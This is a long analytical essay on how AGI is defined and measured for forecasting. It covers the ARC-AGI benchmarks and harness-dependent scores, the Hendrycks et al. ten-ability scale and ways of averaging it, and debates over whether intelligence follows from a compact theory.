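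The score is the share of puzzles solved, so it measures skill. The design is meant to control the rest of the formula. Each puzzle gives only a few examples to limit experience, is unfamiliar so that solving it requires generalisation, and relies on Core Knowledge to keep priors similar for people and machines. The score is therefore a guide to intelligence in Chollet's sense only if these controls work.

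For several years they seemed to. According to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the winner of the first competition, in 2020, solved about 20% of the private puzzles by brute-force search. In 2024, competitors reached 53.5% with systems that continued training during the test. OpenAI's o1 and o3, which reason at length before answering, then made the first notable progress by general-purpose models. Language models that answer without such reasoning still did badly in March 2026.

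The foundation, which Chollet co-founded, released ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025. The new test kept the grids but required several steps of reasoning, so people took about 300 seconds per puzzle instead of 30. More than 400 untrained people tested the puzzles to confirm that every one was solvable. The best entry in that year's competition scored 24%, and GPT-5 Pro scored about 18%. By March 2026, the foundation was citing progress on ARC-AGI-2 as evidence that the latest models "excel at reasoning".

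But the foundation also believed that the controls had failed. A developer can repeatedly have a model invent puzzles, solve them, check the answers automatically and train on the successful reasoning. Once the model has trained on millions of puzzles, the private ones contain little that is new to it. The foundation's evidence came from Google's Gemini 3. Models receive ARC puzzles as grids of numbers, and the foundation's prompt mentioned neither ARC nor which colour each number stood for. Gemini's reasoning still referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, the colours ARC uses.

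This is good evidence that Gemini's training included ARC material, though it doesn't show how much of the score depended on it. In the formula, a model trained this way has large priors, so a high score no longer implies efficient learning. Chollet warned in 2019 against tests that use tasks for which people can generate new data at will, but his own puzzles turned out to allow this.

### ARC-AGI-3 and GPT-6 Astra

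ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with small video games. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells and can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody explains what the keys do or how to win. Each game has at least six levels, and the later ones combine rules from the earlier ones.

The designers took more care over novelty this time. They avoided letters, numbers, familiar symbols and anything close to an existing game. They treated two of their own games as too similar if they found a single program that could solve both and was at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined. This is a practical version of the reasoning behind Kolmogorov complexity. They also had random players take up to a million steps, to make sure that nobody could win a level after the first by luck.

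The scoring also changed. About 500 members of the public played the games, and the baseline for each level is the median number of actions taken by those who finished it. A system that takes twice as many actions gets 25% of the credit (*Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition*, 2026). Later levels count for more, according to *Schema* (2026), which also lists 25 public games, 55 semi-private games for official testing and 55 private games for competitions.

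Counting actions brings the score closer to Chollet's formula, because each action is a piece of experience. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the report on the previous competition, expressed hope that this would allow the first formal comparison of how efficiently people and AI systems learn. But a system can reason for any length of time between moves without lowering its score, and the score doesn't adjust for what the system knew before the game began.

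At the launch in March 2026, frontier models scored below 1%. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol later scored 7.8%, and in September its successor, GPT-6 Astra, scored either 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the *harness*. This is the software that shows the model each frame, passes on its moves and controls what it can remember. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the results for each level of reasoning effort on the semi-private games:

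| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories (compaction). OpenAI had already argued for both settings in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026). With the settings turned on, GPT-5.6 Sol finished all six levels of a game in which no frontier model on the leaderboard had got past the first.

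Many news reports compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although only Sol's score came from the Standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* corrected the outlet's own coverage and gave the fair comparison as 62.7% against 7.8%. That difference of about 55 points is still very large, but at low effort, changing the harness alone raised Astra's score by about 80 points.

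Chollet's formula applies to a whole system, and the same model with a different memory is a different system, so the model has no single real score. ARC Prize uses the Standard harness for comparisons and thinks a future AGI should be able to succeed with it. But the people who set the human baseline, who had no notepad, could remember what they had been thinking a moment earlier. In this respect, the Provider Adapter harness seems closer to the human conditions.

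With that harness and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. Once a frontier model understands how a game works, it generally plays about as efficiently as a person, although ARC Prize had expected AI systems to keep needing many more actions than people even after they could solve the games. But the 99.9% run cost $18,817, or roughly $340 for each of the 55 games, while human players received about $13 per game attempted, plus $5 for each game completed.

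### What a saturated test shows

ARC Prize called the result a major milestone but said it was "not claiming that it is AGI". ARC Prize defines AGI as a system that can learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, but much of what people learn to do has neither.

The near-perfect score is consistent with Chollet's definition, which always measures intelligence relative to a range of tasks. For small games with fixed rules, Astra now seems to need no more experience than people do. But his formula also accounts for priors, and nobody has measured Astra's. If Astra trained on millions of similar games, it deserves a lower score than a person who did equally well without that training. This is less of a worry than it was for ARC-AGI-2 because the games were designed to be novel, but it remains a concern because anyone can study the 25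 public games and build more like them.

Low scores are hard to interpret too. Sol's results tripled without any change to the model, so its earlier failures were partly failures of memory. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* argues that "Perception, Not Planning, Governs ARC-AGI-3". In *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, Khoja and Hiscott (2025) describe similar evidence from the older ARC puzzles. An engineer enlarged the puzzles without changing their logic, and models did much worse, though a person would hardly notice the difference. Forecasters who took such scores as evidence that models could not reason would have expected slower progress than they should have.

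It is also unclear whether success on ARC predicts success at anything else. Boring required such evidence of any intelligence test, and Chollet wrote that a benchmark should come with evidence of its statistical relationship with real-world tasks. *On the Measure of a Model* (Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard, 2025) compared models' results on ARC-AGI-1 and 2 with their ratings on LMArena, where users vote for the better of two answers, and with their results on tests of question answering, information extraction and coding. The models that did best on ARC were often not the best elsewhere. User votes are a doubtful standard, since people may prefer a pleasant answer to a correct one, but the practical tests are harder to dismiss. The comparison predates ARC-AGI-3, which may be a better predictor.

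If a forecaster had decided in March 2026 to count a score of 90% on ARC-AGI-3 as AGI, that milestone would have arrived within about six months, and the people who made the test would have denied that it was AGI. The foundation describes the gap between AI and people as a moving target that needs new tests as AI improves. It said at the launch that saturating the benchmark would not prove AGI, and its definition has stayed the same, so the new tests don't quite amount to changing the standard. But the definition covers "any skill a human can" acquire without listing those skills, so there is no agreed point at which testing would be complete. It gives researchers a goal, but it is not yet an operational definition of AGI.

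### Ten abilities from human testing

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI that is at least as versatile and proficient in its thinking as a "well-educated adult", and lists what to test. Its many co-authors include Yoshua Bengio, who has warned of the dangers of advanced AI, and Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of claims about AI progress, so people with very different expectations of AI can accept the same definition.

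The list comes from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists built from a century of statistical work on human test scores. The theory has three levels, with general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning and visual processing in the middle, and dozens of narrow abilities, such as remembering a story, at the bottom. According to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), Hendrycks and colleagues took a list of 16 broad abilities by the psychologist Kevin McGrew, a co-author of the definition, left out six physical or sensory ones, and based their ten on the rest. Each of the ten is worth 10 points, and a total of 100 counts as AGI.

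| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

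A third of the 30-point gain came from visual and auditory processing, where GPT-4 had scored zero. Neither model could store new memories after its training. Khoja and Hiscott expected ordinary engineering to close most of the other gaps, but thought memory storage would need a breakthrough on the scale of the first reasoning models. Khoja, who co-authored the definition, has also used the score to forecast dates for AGI.

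Hendrycks and colleagues published scores only for these two models. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* still takes its profile of a frontier model from their table. The 57% describes a model from August 2025, so forecasters shouldn't quote it as the level of AI in late 2026. Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 suggest that on-the-spot reasoning, at least, has improved a good deal since then.

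As an operational definition, this is a clear improvement on "any skill a human can" acquire, but it is less exact than an IQ test. Hendrycks and colleagues describe the tasks and give examples, but let graders choose the best available tests and judge the results, and they accept that different graders may reach different scores. A score of 100% also requires more than the phrase "well-educated adult" suggests, because it represents someone who has mastered all ten areas. Most people with a degree would fall short, so a forecaster who used 100% as the threshold for human-level AI would set it above the level of most humans.

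The definition also differs from Chollet's on breadth. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which assesses rival definitions of AGI, notes that breadth here means covering many areas and does not require a system to cope with new conditions. Learning makes up a modest part of the total score. Memory storage is worth 10 points, and a test of inferring an unstated rule from feedback, which is close to what ARC-AGI-3 requires, is worth 1. A system could therefore score nearly 90 points while learning almost nothing after its training, and Chollet would hardly call it intelligent.

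The two approaches also treat workarounds differently. Hendrycks and colleagues use the term "capability contortions" for a system's use of one ability to hide the lack of another. Their main example is a model that keeps a huge amount of text in its working memory because it cannot store anything permanently. They object that this takes a lot of computation and fails on tasks that last days or weeks. Compaction, which helped Astra reach 99.9%, looks like a workaround of the same kind, and it was good enough for short games. The same system could therefore meet one definition and fail the other, and a forecaster who wants to predict what AI can do for an employer would need to know how long the tasks last.

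Borrowing tests from psychology also carries a risk, because a test that measures an ability reasonably well in people may not measure the same ability in a model. Khoja and Hiscott report that leading models scored 15 to 40 points higher on Raven's Progressive Matrices, a test of visual reasoning, when they received the problems as text instead of images. An examiner who used only the images would have blamed poor reasoning for errors that were partly due to difficulty reading the images.

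### Combining the ten scores

Adding up the points amounts to taking the arithmetic mean of the ten abilities, so strength in one makes up for weakness in another. A system with nine abilities at 100% and one at 0% has an arithmetic mean of 90%. Its geometric mean, the tenth root of the product of the ten scores, is 0%. The harmonic mean, the reciprocal of the average of the scores' reciprocals, penalizes low scores even more. The table shows what happens as the weak ability improves.

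| Tenth ability | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90% | 0% | 0% |
| 1% | 90% | 63% | 9% |
| 10% | 91% | 79% | 53% |
| 50% | 95% | 93% | 91% |

Hendrycks and colleagues give the same warning about their own score. A system that scored 90% overall but couldn't store long-term memories would have a kind of amnesia, so they recommend publishing the whole profile along with the total.

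In *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, Fourati (2025) proposes a score that penalises weak abilities. He argues that abilities depend on one another, as reasoning depends on working memory, so the weakest can limit the whole system. The arithmetic, geometric and harmonic means belong to a family in which a number, p, controls how far strengths can make up for weaknesses. The value of p is 1 for the arithmetic mean, 0 for the geometric and −1 for the harmonic. Fourati averages the means for all values of p from −1 to 1. GPT-4 then scores 7% and GPT-5 scores 24%. With the arithmetic mean alone, he gets 58% for GPT-5, one percentage point above the published total.

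He supports the lower figure by noting that it is closer to GPT-5's results on ARC-AGI-2, which were about 10% to 18% depending on the version. This is weak support, because there is no reason to expect the share of puzzles solved to equal an average over ten abilities.

Fourati's score for GPT-5 also depends on how he treats zeros. GPT-5 scored zero for memory storage, which would make its geometric mean zero, so he replaces that zero with one millionth of full marks and gets 16%. Using one thousandth would have given about 31%, and one billionth about 8%, but none of these values is based on anything known about GPT-5's memory.

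The strict geometric mean has no floor, but it is very sensitive to how we divide up the abilities. McGrew lists 16 abilities and counts storing and retrieving long-term memories as one, while Hendrycks and colleagues count them as two. If we merge them again and give GPT-5 the average of its two scores, its geometric mean rises from 0% to about 54%, while its arithmetic mean rises only from 57% to 61%. Dividing the abilities more finely lowers the geometric mean. When Fourati applied a geometric mean to the parts of each ability, GPT-5's score for on-the-spot reasoning fell from 70% to 19% or 5%, depending on the weights, and its scores for visual and auditory processing fell to nearly zero.

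Strict averages can also jump when a system has barely changed. If GPT-5's memory storage score rose from 0% to 1% and nothing else changed, its geometric mean would jump from 0% to about 39%. Anyone extrapolating such a score would see no progress for years and then a sudden leap.

Weaknesses differ in how much they limit a person overall. A profoundly deaf professor would score zero for auditory processing, and so have a geometric mean of zero, but would still have general intelligence. Someone who could form no new memories would also score zero on one ability, but would be unable to do most jobs. Any formula that treats all ten abilities alike will penalise these two weaknesses equally. To do better, we would need to know how much each ability matters for the work in question.

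### The objection that there is no single scale

Some critics think the search for a better formula is misguided. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments, much as Legg and Hutter do, but deny that it forms a scale. There are a great many possible goals and environments, and no privileged way to sort and weight them. They argue that for any model that gives a system a precise level of general intelligence, another model will be about as plausible and give a very different result.

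They expect AI to remain a "strange intelligence" that combines superhuman abilities with mistakes few people would make. If so, a ridiculous mistake is poor evidence that a system lacks general intelligence, just as falling for an optical illusion is poor evidence that a person lacks it. An excellent result on one kind of test is equally poor evidence of broad ability.

In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026), Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, including Yann LeCun, go further and argue that not even people are general. Their example is Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the greatest chess player ever, who is bad at chess compared with an ordinary computer program. We think of him as good because we compare him with other people. They reject the definitions of Chollet and of Hendrycks and colleagues as inconsistent, because both call human abilities "general".

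Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk responded to an earlier form of this argument by saying that the human brain is general in the way a Turing machine is, since with enough time, memory and data it could learn anything computable. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that real people have limited time and memory and can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. They are right, but this matters little for forecasting, because a forecaster can ask when machines will match people across human work without using the word "general".

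Their own proposal is Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence, which can learn to outperform people at any important task people do and can also do tasks people can't. They would measure it by how fast a system adapts to new tasks. This is close to Chollet's idea, but someone still has to decide which tasks are important. Dhar and colleagues would replace intelligence with generality, meaning expected performance over a distribution of tasks, but someone likewise has to choose the distribution.

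The usual reply to the critics is that the number of possible tasks doesn't matter much if performance on them is correlated. People who do well on one cognitive test tend to do well on others, which is why psychologists can summarise much of the pattern in human scores with one general factor. If AI systems showed the same pattern, different weightings of the tasks would produce similar rankings, so the choice of weighting would matter less.

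There is evidence that the abilities of AI systems correlate with each other, at least in part. Hendrycks and colleagues cite two studies from 2024, by Ilić and Gignac and by Ren and colleagues, which found that many AI capabilities correlate highly with the computing power used in initial training. Two abilities that both correlate strongly enough with a third quantity must also correlate with each other. If each has a correlation of 0.9 with computing power, their correlation with each other is at least 2 × 0.9² − 1, or 0.62. If each has a correlation of only 0.7, the minimum is slightly below zero, so the two abilities need not be positively correlated. The argument for a general factor therefore depends on how high the correlations with computing power are.

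Even a strong factor could result from differences in model size, because size alone will make most scores rise together when a sample includes both tiny and huge models. The leading models at any one time are closer in size, and their strengths may differ much more, as Dhar and colleagues' comparisons suggest. The factor also need not be a single ability. In the early twentieth century, the psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed that test scores will correlate if each test draws on many small, independent abilities and the tests share some of them.

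More importantly for AGI, a factor that ranks AI systems against one another doesn't establish where people belong in the ranking. GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics and none in memory storage, an extraordinary profile for a person. Its total could be anything from 0%, if all the weight were on memory storage, to 100%, if it were all on mathematics. Chilson and Schwitzgebel's objection is therefore strong against the claim that GPT-5 was 57% of the way to a human being.

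The objection is much weaker against some other comparisons. GPT-5 scored at least as high as GPT-4 on all ten abilities, so no choice of weights could put GPT-4 ahead. The definition's threshold doesn't depend on the weights either, as long as every ability has some weight, because a system can reach 100% only by getting full marks in everything. A forecaster can therefore ask when an AI system will meet a stated standard in every ability on a list, without deciding how much each ability is worth. But the date then depends entirely on whichever ability comes last, even if, like the professor's hearing, it is one a system could do without.

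## Judging whether intelligence follows from a few principles

The definitions examined so far are attempts to measure intelligence formally, and none of them would explain how an intelligent system works. That would take a compact theory, and people disagree about whether intelligence has one. Forecasters care about this because if intelligence follows from a few principles, AI might arrive in a different way, and perhaps at a different time.

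### Einsteins or a Swiss army knife

John McCarthy, who co-wrote the Dartmouth proposal, once guessed that human-level AI might need "1.7 Einsteins, 2 Maxwells, 5 Faradays and .3 Manhattan Projects", with the project coming after the conceptual breakthroughs. Salamon, Rayhawk and Kramár (2010), in *How Intelligible is Intelligence?*, place his view at one end of a scale, where the hard part is finding a theory about as compact as special relativity, which engineers could then apply. The evolutionary psychologists Leda Cosmides and John Tooby are at the other end with their "swiss army knife" view. They think human intelligence is a collection of special-purpose tools that evolution added one at a time to suit our surroundings. If so, AI researchers would have to collect techniques for one domain after another.

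Salamon and colleagues call the scale the "intelligibility of intelligence", meaning how far *efficient* algorithms for general intelligence follow from simple general principles. Efficiency matters because simple algorithms for general learning already exist if we ignore how much computation they need. Given unlimited data and computing power, a program of under 100 lines can predict any data source at least as well as any computable rival. AIXI is a similar case. We can't tell from these algorithms whether anything so short could run on a real computer.

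The more intelligible intelligence is, they argued, the more we should expect six things:

- Human-level AI comes from a conceptual breakthrough, rather than from the gradual addition of hardware or special-case tricks.
- It therefore comes without much warning.
- If progress comes through neuroscience, researchers see why the brain works, and build something like it, before they can copy a whole brain in a computer.
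- Superhuman AIs have a large advantage over people in designing still more powerful algorithms.
- AI may therefore improve rather suddenly once it passes the human level.
- People may be able to understand intelligence well enough to build transparent AIs that are demonstrably safe, even far above the human level.

If intelligence is less intelligible, we should expect gradual progress, black-box systems, heuristics copied from the brain, and designs too complicated to prove things about or control in advance.

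The six consequences do not include a date for AI's arrival. If AI depends on one missing idea, someone could have that idea next year or in a hundred years. A forecaster who believes in a compact theory that nobody has found yet should therefore spread the probability over a wide range of dates. One who expects techniques to accumulate gradually can rely more on the current rate of progress.

### The evidence from brains

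If intelligence rests on a few principles, evolution should be able to increase it by adding more copies of existing brain structures, much as adding identical circuits can speed up a parallel computer. If intelligence is a collection of tricks, each increase requires new ones. Salamon and colleagues compare such a collection to the Manhattan phone book, where no simple edit to the first half would produce the numbers in the second. Researchers had found that brain size correlates with intelligence in people, in rats and across species, and Salamon and colleagues therefore count this correlation as evidence that intelligence rests on a few principles.

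For people, they cited a meta-analysis from 2005. Pietschnig, Gerdesmann and colleagues (2022), in *Of differing methods, disputed estimates and discordant interpretations*, compare it with other estimates and add the largest analysis so far:

| Estimate | Correlation of brain volume with IQ | Variance explained | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| First study with brain scans | 0.51 | 25% | not given |
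| Meta-analysis, 2005 | 0.33 | 11% | 1,530 |
| Meta-analysis, 2015 | 0.24 | 6% | 6,778 |
| Meta-analysis, 2017 | 0.31 | 10% | 1,758 |
| Meta-analysis, 2022 | 0.24 | 6% | over 26,000 |

Nave and colleagues (2018) give a correlation of 0.29 for the 2005 analysis instead of 0.33. The higher figure probably includes a correction for samples that cover a narrower range of people than the whole population. The 2017 analysis used only about a fifth of the samples available in 2015, and it estimated that the true figure for the best intelligence tests was about 0.40. Pietschnig and colleagues tried many ways to select and combine the studies. The results ranged from 0.10 to 0.37, but three quarters of the reasonable estimates were no higher than 0.26. They also found signs that selective reporting had inflated the correlation.

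The correlation between brain volume and IQ is real but smaller than it looked in 2010. At 0.24, people whose brain volume is one standard deviation above average would score about 3.6 IQ points above average (0.24 × 15). This is weak evidence for a compact theory. Good nutrition in childhood could increase both brain size and test scores. The rival view, that intelligence is a collection of specialized abilities, can also explain the correlation, because a larger brain could improve each ability separately. Pietschnig, Penke and colleagues (2015), in *Meta-analysis of associations between human brain volume and intelligence differences*, had already warned against treating brain size as a direct stand-in for intelligence.

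The evidence across species is harder to interpret. A 2007 study found that overall brain size was the best predictor of cognitive ability in non-human primates. But according to *Reconsidering the evolution of brain, cognition, and behavior in birds and mammals* (2013), larger animals also need more brain to run their bodies, so of two species with equally large brains, the one with the smaller body should have more capacity to spare. *Inhibitory control tests in non-human animals*, a 2025 review, lists several results that support the hypothesis that brain size predicts cognitive ability, but still calls it "highly controversial". For example, relative brain size predicted success at problem-solving across 39 species of carnivore, and larger-brained dog breeds were better at holding back an action. In *Group Size Predicts Social but Not Nonsocial Cognition in Lemurs* (2013), neither absolute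 nor relative brain size predicted how well lemurs did on a social task, though the study compared only a handful of species.

Birds are a particular problem for the idea that more of the same brain tissue means more intelligence. *Bird brains* (Chappell, 2016) discusses an experiment in which birds with larger brains showed better self-control than other birds, as the idea predicts. But birds also did as well as primates with much larger brains, so how a brain is organised must matter a good deal. The data are also not very reliable. *Problems with using comparative analyses of avian brain size to test hypotheses* (Hooper, Brett and Thornton, 2022) compared measurements for more than 1,000 bird species and found substantial differences between datasets.

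Salamon and colleagues also appealed to convergent evolution. Complex learning evolved separately in octopuses and their relatives, crows, parrots, elephants and primates, whose last common ancestor resembled a flatworm. Complex learning therefore seems relatively easy to evolve from that starting point. The first nervous systems may have been much harder to evolve, and their appearance on Earth doesn't show otherwise, because only planets where they evolved have observers. Convergence is better evidence about how hard intelligence is to build than about whether it follows from a few principles. It suggests that a blind search can find complex learning repeatedly, but what it finds could still be too complicated to summarise.

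Their evidence from AI and human culture was mixed. AI had advanced through general ideas such as Bayesian networks and through special tricks such as Google's PageRank. Human societies had become more capable through the scientific method, but also through potato farming and Arabic numerals. They also noted that people can reuse a special ability for other purposes, for example by picturing abstract ideas in space, so a large enough set of special tools might add up to something like general intelligence. They concluded only that the evidence "weakly" suggested that AI design may be relatively intelligible, and the later studies of brain size make even that conclusion look slightly too strong.

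### Momentum and fitness

In 2018 the AI researcher Richard Ngo thought that many people in AI safety treated intelligence as if it were like momentum, and he suspected it was more like evolutionary fitness. Physicists can describe momentum with exact equations and prove things about it. Fitness is just as important in biology, but biologists can't calculate it from a simple equation in a few basic traits, because they would need to know nearly everything about the organism's genes, body and surroundings. Ngo argued that human and animal minds are messy, and so are neural networks, the closest thing to them that anyone has built. He did not think AIXI counted against his view, just as he would not call physics a simple and powerful description of biology.

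Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on AI safety, replied that fitness has a good definition, the expected number of descendants, and that biologists routinely study evolution with mathematical models. Particular organisms are messy because each is one arbitrary result out of a vast number of possible ones. There could be a fairly simple theory of which continents a planet can have and which shapes are more likely, even though nobody expects a simple equation for the coastline of Africa. Similarly, a theory of intelligence would describe the range of possible minds, although any one brain might be as irregular as a coastline.

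Ngo answered that defining fitness by counting descendants only gives it a formal measure. Average performance on a broad set of tasks could do the same for intelligence, but it wouldn't explain how a mind solves any of them. He also doubted that a general theory would help engineers. For example, the theory of evolution predicts that species adapt faster if they reproduce sexually, but that doesn't help someone build a better bird.

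Kosoy thought the bird was a misleading example because it involves altering an existing, badly organised system. An engineer designing a car from scratch benefits greatly from mechanics and thermodynamics, however complicated the car is. She also pointed to cryptography, which people practised for thousands of years with almost no theory. An observer in the 1930s might have concluded that the subject was too messy to have a theory, but modern cryptographers could hardly work without one.

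Ngo and Kosoy disagree less than it first appears. Both accept that individual minds are messy and that some general statements about minds are true. They differ over whether those statements can be detailed enough to help someone build an intelligent system or make one safe, and analogies with momentum or fitness can't settle that question.

Matrix multiplication is a more useful comparison because it involves algorithms. The textbook way to multiply two n-by-n tables of numbers takes about n³ steps. Mathematicians have found methods that take about n^2.8 and n^2.4 steps, but the faster methods are more complicated. If algorithms for intelligence follow the same pattern, the good ones could be too complicated to understand even if the crude ones are simple. Kosoy allowed that there might be an endless series of better and more complicated algorithms, each requiring a lot of resources to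 find. She thought this would make long timelines much more likely, because evolution's search used enormous resources that people could not easily match.

### Regularities and new ways of thinking

In *Intelligence Isn't Ineffable*, an online supplement to their book about the dangers of superintelligence, Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) argue that things that happen repeatedly usually have a common cause that people can understand. Long before chemistry, someone could have guessed that fire was understandable, because it burned in many places and in much the same way each time. Last week's winning lottery numbers, by contrast, follow no such pattern.

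They see the same kind of regularity in human intelligence. A bee's brain is specialised for life in a hive and cannot build a dam. Human brains could have needed a separate area for every kind of task, including one for nuclear reactors. But more or less the same genes that let people chip handaxes later let them invent farming, guns and reactors, so those genes must produce something that works across many tasks. Under the no-free-lunch theorems, no learner can outperform the rest in every possible world, so the pattern must lie partly in our world and partly in our brains.

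Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that some parts of intelligence already have a theory. Solomonoff's work gives an exact sense in which Maxwell's equations are simpler than "my neighbour is a witch". Programmers wrote the code for the chess computer Deep Blue by hand, and people understand all the principles it uses. They respond to the claim that nobody will ever understand intelligence by noting that scientists have overturned similar claims before, including the belief that chemistry could never explain life.

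They concede that large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, may have no short and complete description, because the same behaviour could come from machinery in a thousand different places in the network. They compare this to a burning log. Chemists understand fire, even though nobody may ever predict which fragment of wood will become the first ember to float away.

Kaarel Hänni, in *general intelligence is not that definite*, thinks intelligence differs from fire in a way that weakens this argument. Unlike a fire, which doesn't look for better ways to burn, a thinking system keeps finding better ways to think and making them part of itself. People invented words, writing, algebra and p-values, and then thought with them. Someone who knows linear algebra well no longer translates each problem into more basic terms, because vectors and matrices have become part of how they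 think. If pressed for a short explanation of thinking, Hänni would say "one finds good components for thinking, and puts them to use", but he doesn't believe there is any finite list of the components.

He also distinguishes specifying something from understanding it. A cube is easy to specify, but few people can see at once that its 24 rotations correspond to the 24 ways of rearranging its four long diagonals. The gap between specifying and understanding is much larger for something that keeps changing. Someone who knew the laws of physics and the position of every atom on the early Earth would have a complete specification, but still wouldn't know what evolution would produce. Similarly, a programmer can know every line of the code that trains an AI without understanding the resulting AI.

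Hänni concludes from this that anyone who hopes to understand a system through its fixed basic structure faces a dilemma. If the structure limits how the system thinks, the system will prove hardly any interesting theorems without more computing power than would fit in the galaxy. If the system can reorganise its own thinking, it may prove impressive theorems, but people who know only the basic structure won't understand how. He admits that such very general claims are risky, and that he is unsure whether some clever design could escape the dilemma.

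The progress from handaxes to nuclear reactors fits both accounts. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that human genes stayed much the same over that time, so there may well be a compact theory of how people learn. But nobody could have designed a reactor without the language, mathematics and physics people had accumulated since the handaxe, and a theory of how people learn would not contain nuclear physics. Hänni admits that his account has trouble explaining why abilities in different areas seem to have some unity, which a common learning method would explain.

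The comparison with fire therefore works better for the learner than for what it learns. A chemist can ignore the path of each ember because it doesn't affect how the fire heats a room. But what an AI has learned largely determines what it can do, so a forecaster can ignore those details only if they average out into regular trends.

### Building without a theory

People who infer long timelines from the lack of a theory of general intelligence assume that engineers need one to build it. The example of evolution can't show whether they do, so engineers' work since 2010 is a better test of that assumption.

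They have built their most capable systems with a simple training rule. A neural network contains a very large number of adjustable values, θ, and a formula called the loss, L, measures how badly it does on its training data. Training repeats one step many times:

new θ = old θ − η × (gradient of L at old θ)

The gradient shows how a small change in each value would affect the loss, so each step moves every value slightly in the direction that reduces the loss. The number η sets the step size. Engineers also choose the network's layout, the data and the task. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) point out in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* that all of this is visible, since researchers can record every value at every step. Networks are hard to understand because these simple ingredients interact in complicated ways.

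Salamon and colleagues associated simple principles with transparent designs, and black boxes with gradual progress and special tricks. They did not foresee deep learning, in which a simple, general training method produces a black box. Some accounts of the brain describe a similar combination. *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine* contrasts the view that evolution supplied a messy collection of separate mechanisms with the "universal learner" hypothesis, that one general algorithm learns most of what the brain can do. If that hypothesis is right, both sides of the 2010 dispute were partly right, because a simple learning method produces complicated results.

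Theory contributed little to deep learning's success. Simon and colleagues are optimistic about theory, but they say engineers still train networks with methods found largely by trial and error, and that theory plays little part in everyday practice. They compare deep learning to the steam engine, which came before thermodynamics and helped inspire it, and to the aeroplane, which did the same for aerodynamics.

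In *What is intelligence?* (Vastola, 2025), the AI researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein points out that the Wright brothers went from flying hundreds of feet to flying tens of miles between 1903 and 1905 without needing to define flight. The example is less helpful for judging whether they needed a theory. They had measured the lift of model wings in a wind tunnel, so they had data to guide them, but they had nothing like a complete account of why wings work.

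AI engineers similarly have some useful regularities but no general theory. The best known are scaling laws, simple formulas for how a network's error falls as its size, data and computing power increase. Engineers use them to help decide how to divide a computing budget. Another result lets them tune the settings of a small network and transfer them to a large one. Simon and colleagues see such results as the beginnings of a theory they call "learning mechanics". Their other evidence includes simplified networks whose training mathematicians can solve exactly, limits such as infinitely wide networks, and patterns that recur across very different systems.

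Learning mechanics is meant to explain the learner, not everything it learns. It would predict averages and overall performance, much as the theory of gases predicts pressure without following each molecule. The inner workings of particular networks are left to a separate field, mechanistic interpretability. Hänni's argument therefore does little to undermine learning mechanics, whose success would not refute him. Scaling laws show that at least some of the details average out. But a formula for a network's average error doesn't predict which skills the network will have at a given error, and a timeline forecast depends on those skills.

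The lack of a compact theory is not by itself a good reason to expect AGI to be far off. Hänni doubts that anyone could ever fully understand thinking, yet he is "pretty sure" that some 1,000-line Python program, run on a 2024 laptop with internet access, would start a process that fairly quickly took over the world. The two beliefs are consistent, though he offers no proof of the second and nobody knows how to write such a program.

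A more careful argument for long timelines, from Kosoy, is that without a theory, people may have to find good algorithms through a search they can't afford. This argument depends more on the assumption about cost than on the lack of a theory. Training has already found networks with many human abilities at an affordable cost. Whether it can produce the remaining abilities at a similar cost is an open question, which forecasters can study directly by tracking costs and results.

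### The case for missing ideas

In *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk* (about 2023), Tsvi Benson-Tilsen argues that the remaining obstacle is a shortage of ideas. By AGI he means a system that affects the world as humanity does, by figuring out how to figure things out and then using what it learns. He expects people to build it by combining a set of significant ideas about intelligence, such as gradient descent (the training rule above), search and universal computation. Each new idea may depend on earlier ones, so adding researchers barely speeds up their discovery. He gave a 3% to 10% chance of AGI in the next 10 to 15 years, another 40% to 45% over the 45 years after that, and a median of about 2075. He said these numbers were very rough and that he had almost no idea how much understanding was still missing.

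This view requires only that training alone won't supply the missing ideas. Those ideas could be numerous and untidy, so the view doesn't depend on a compact theory. He defends the claim about training by answering several arguments that AGI will arrive soon.

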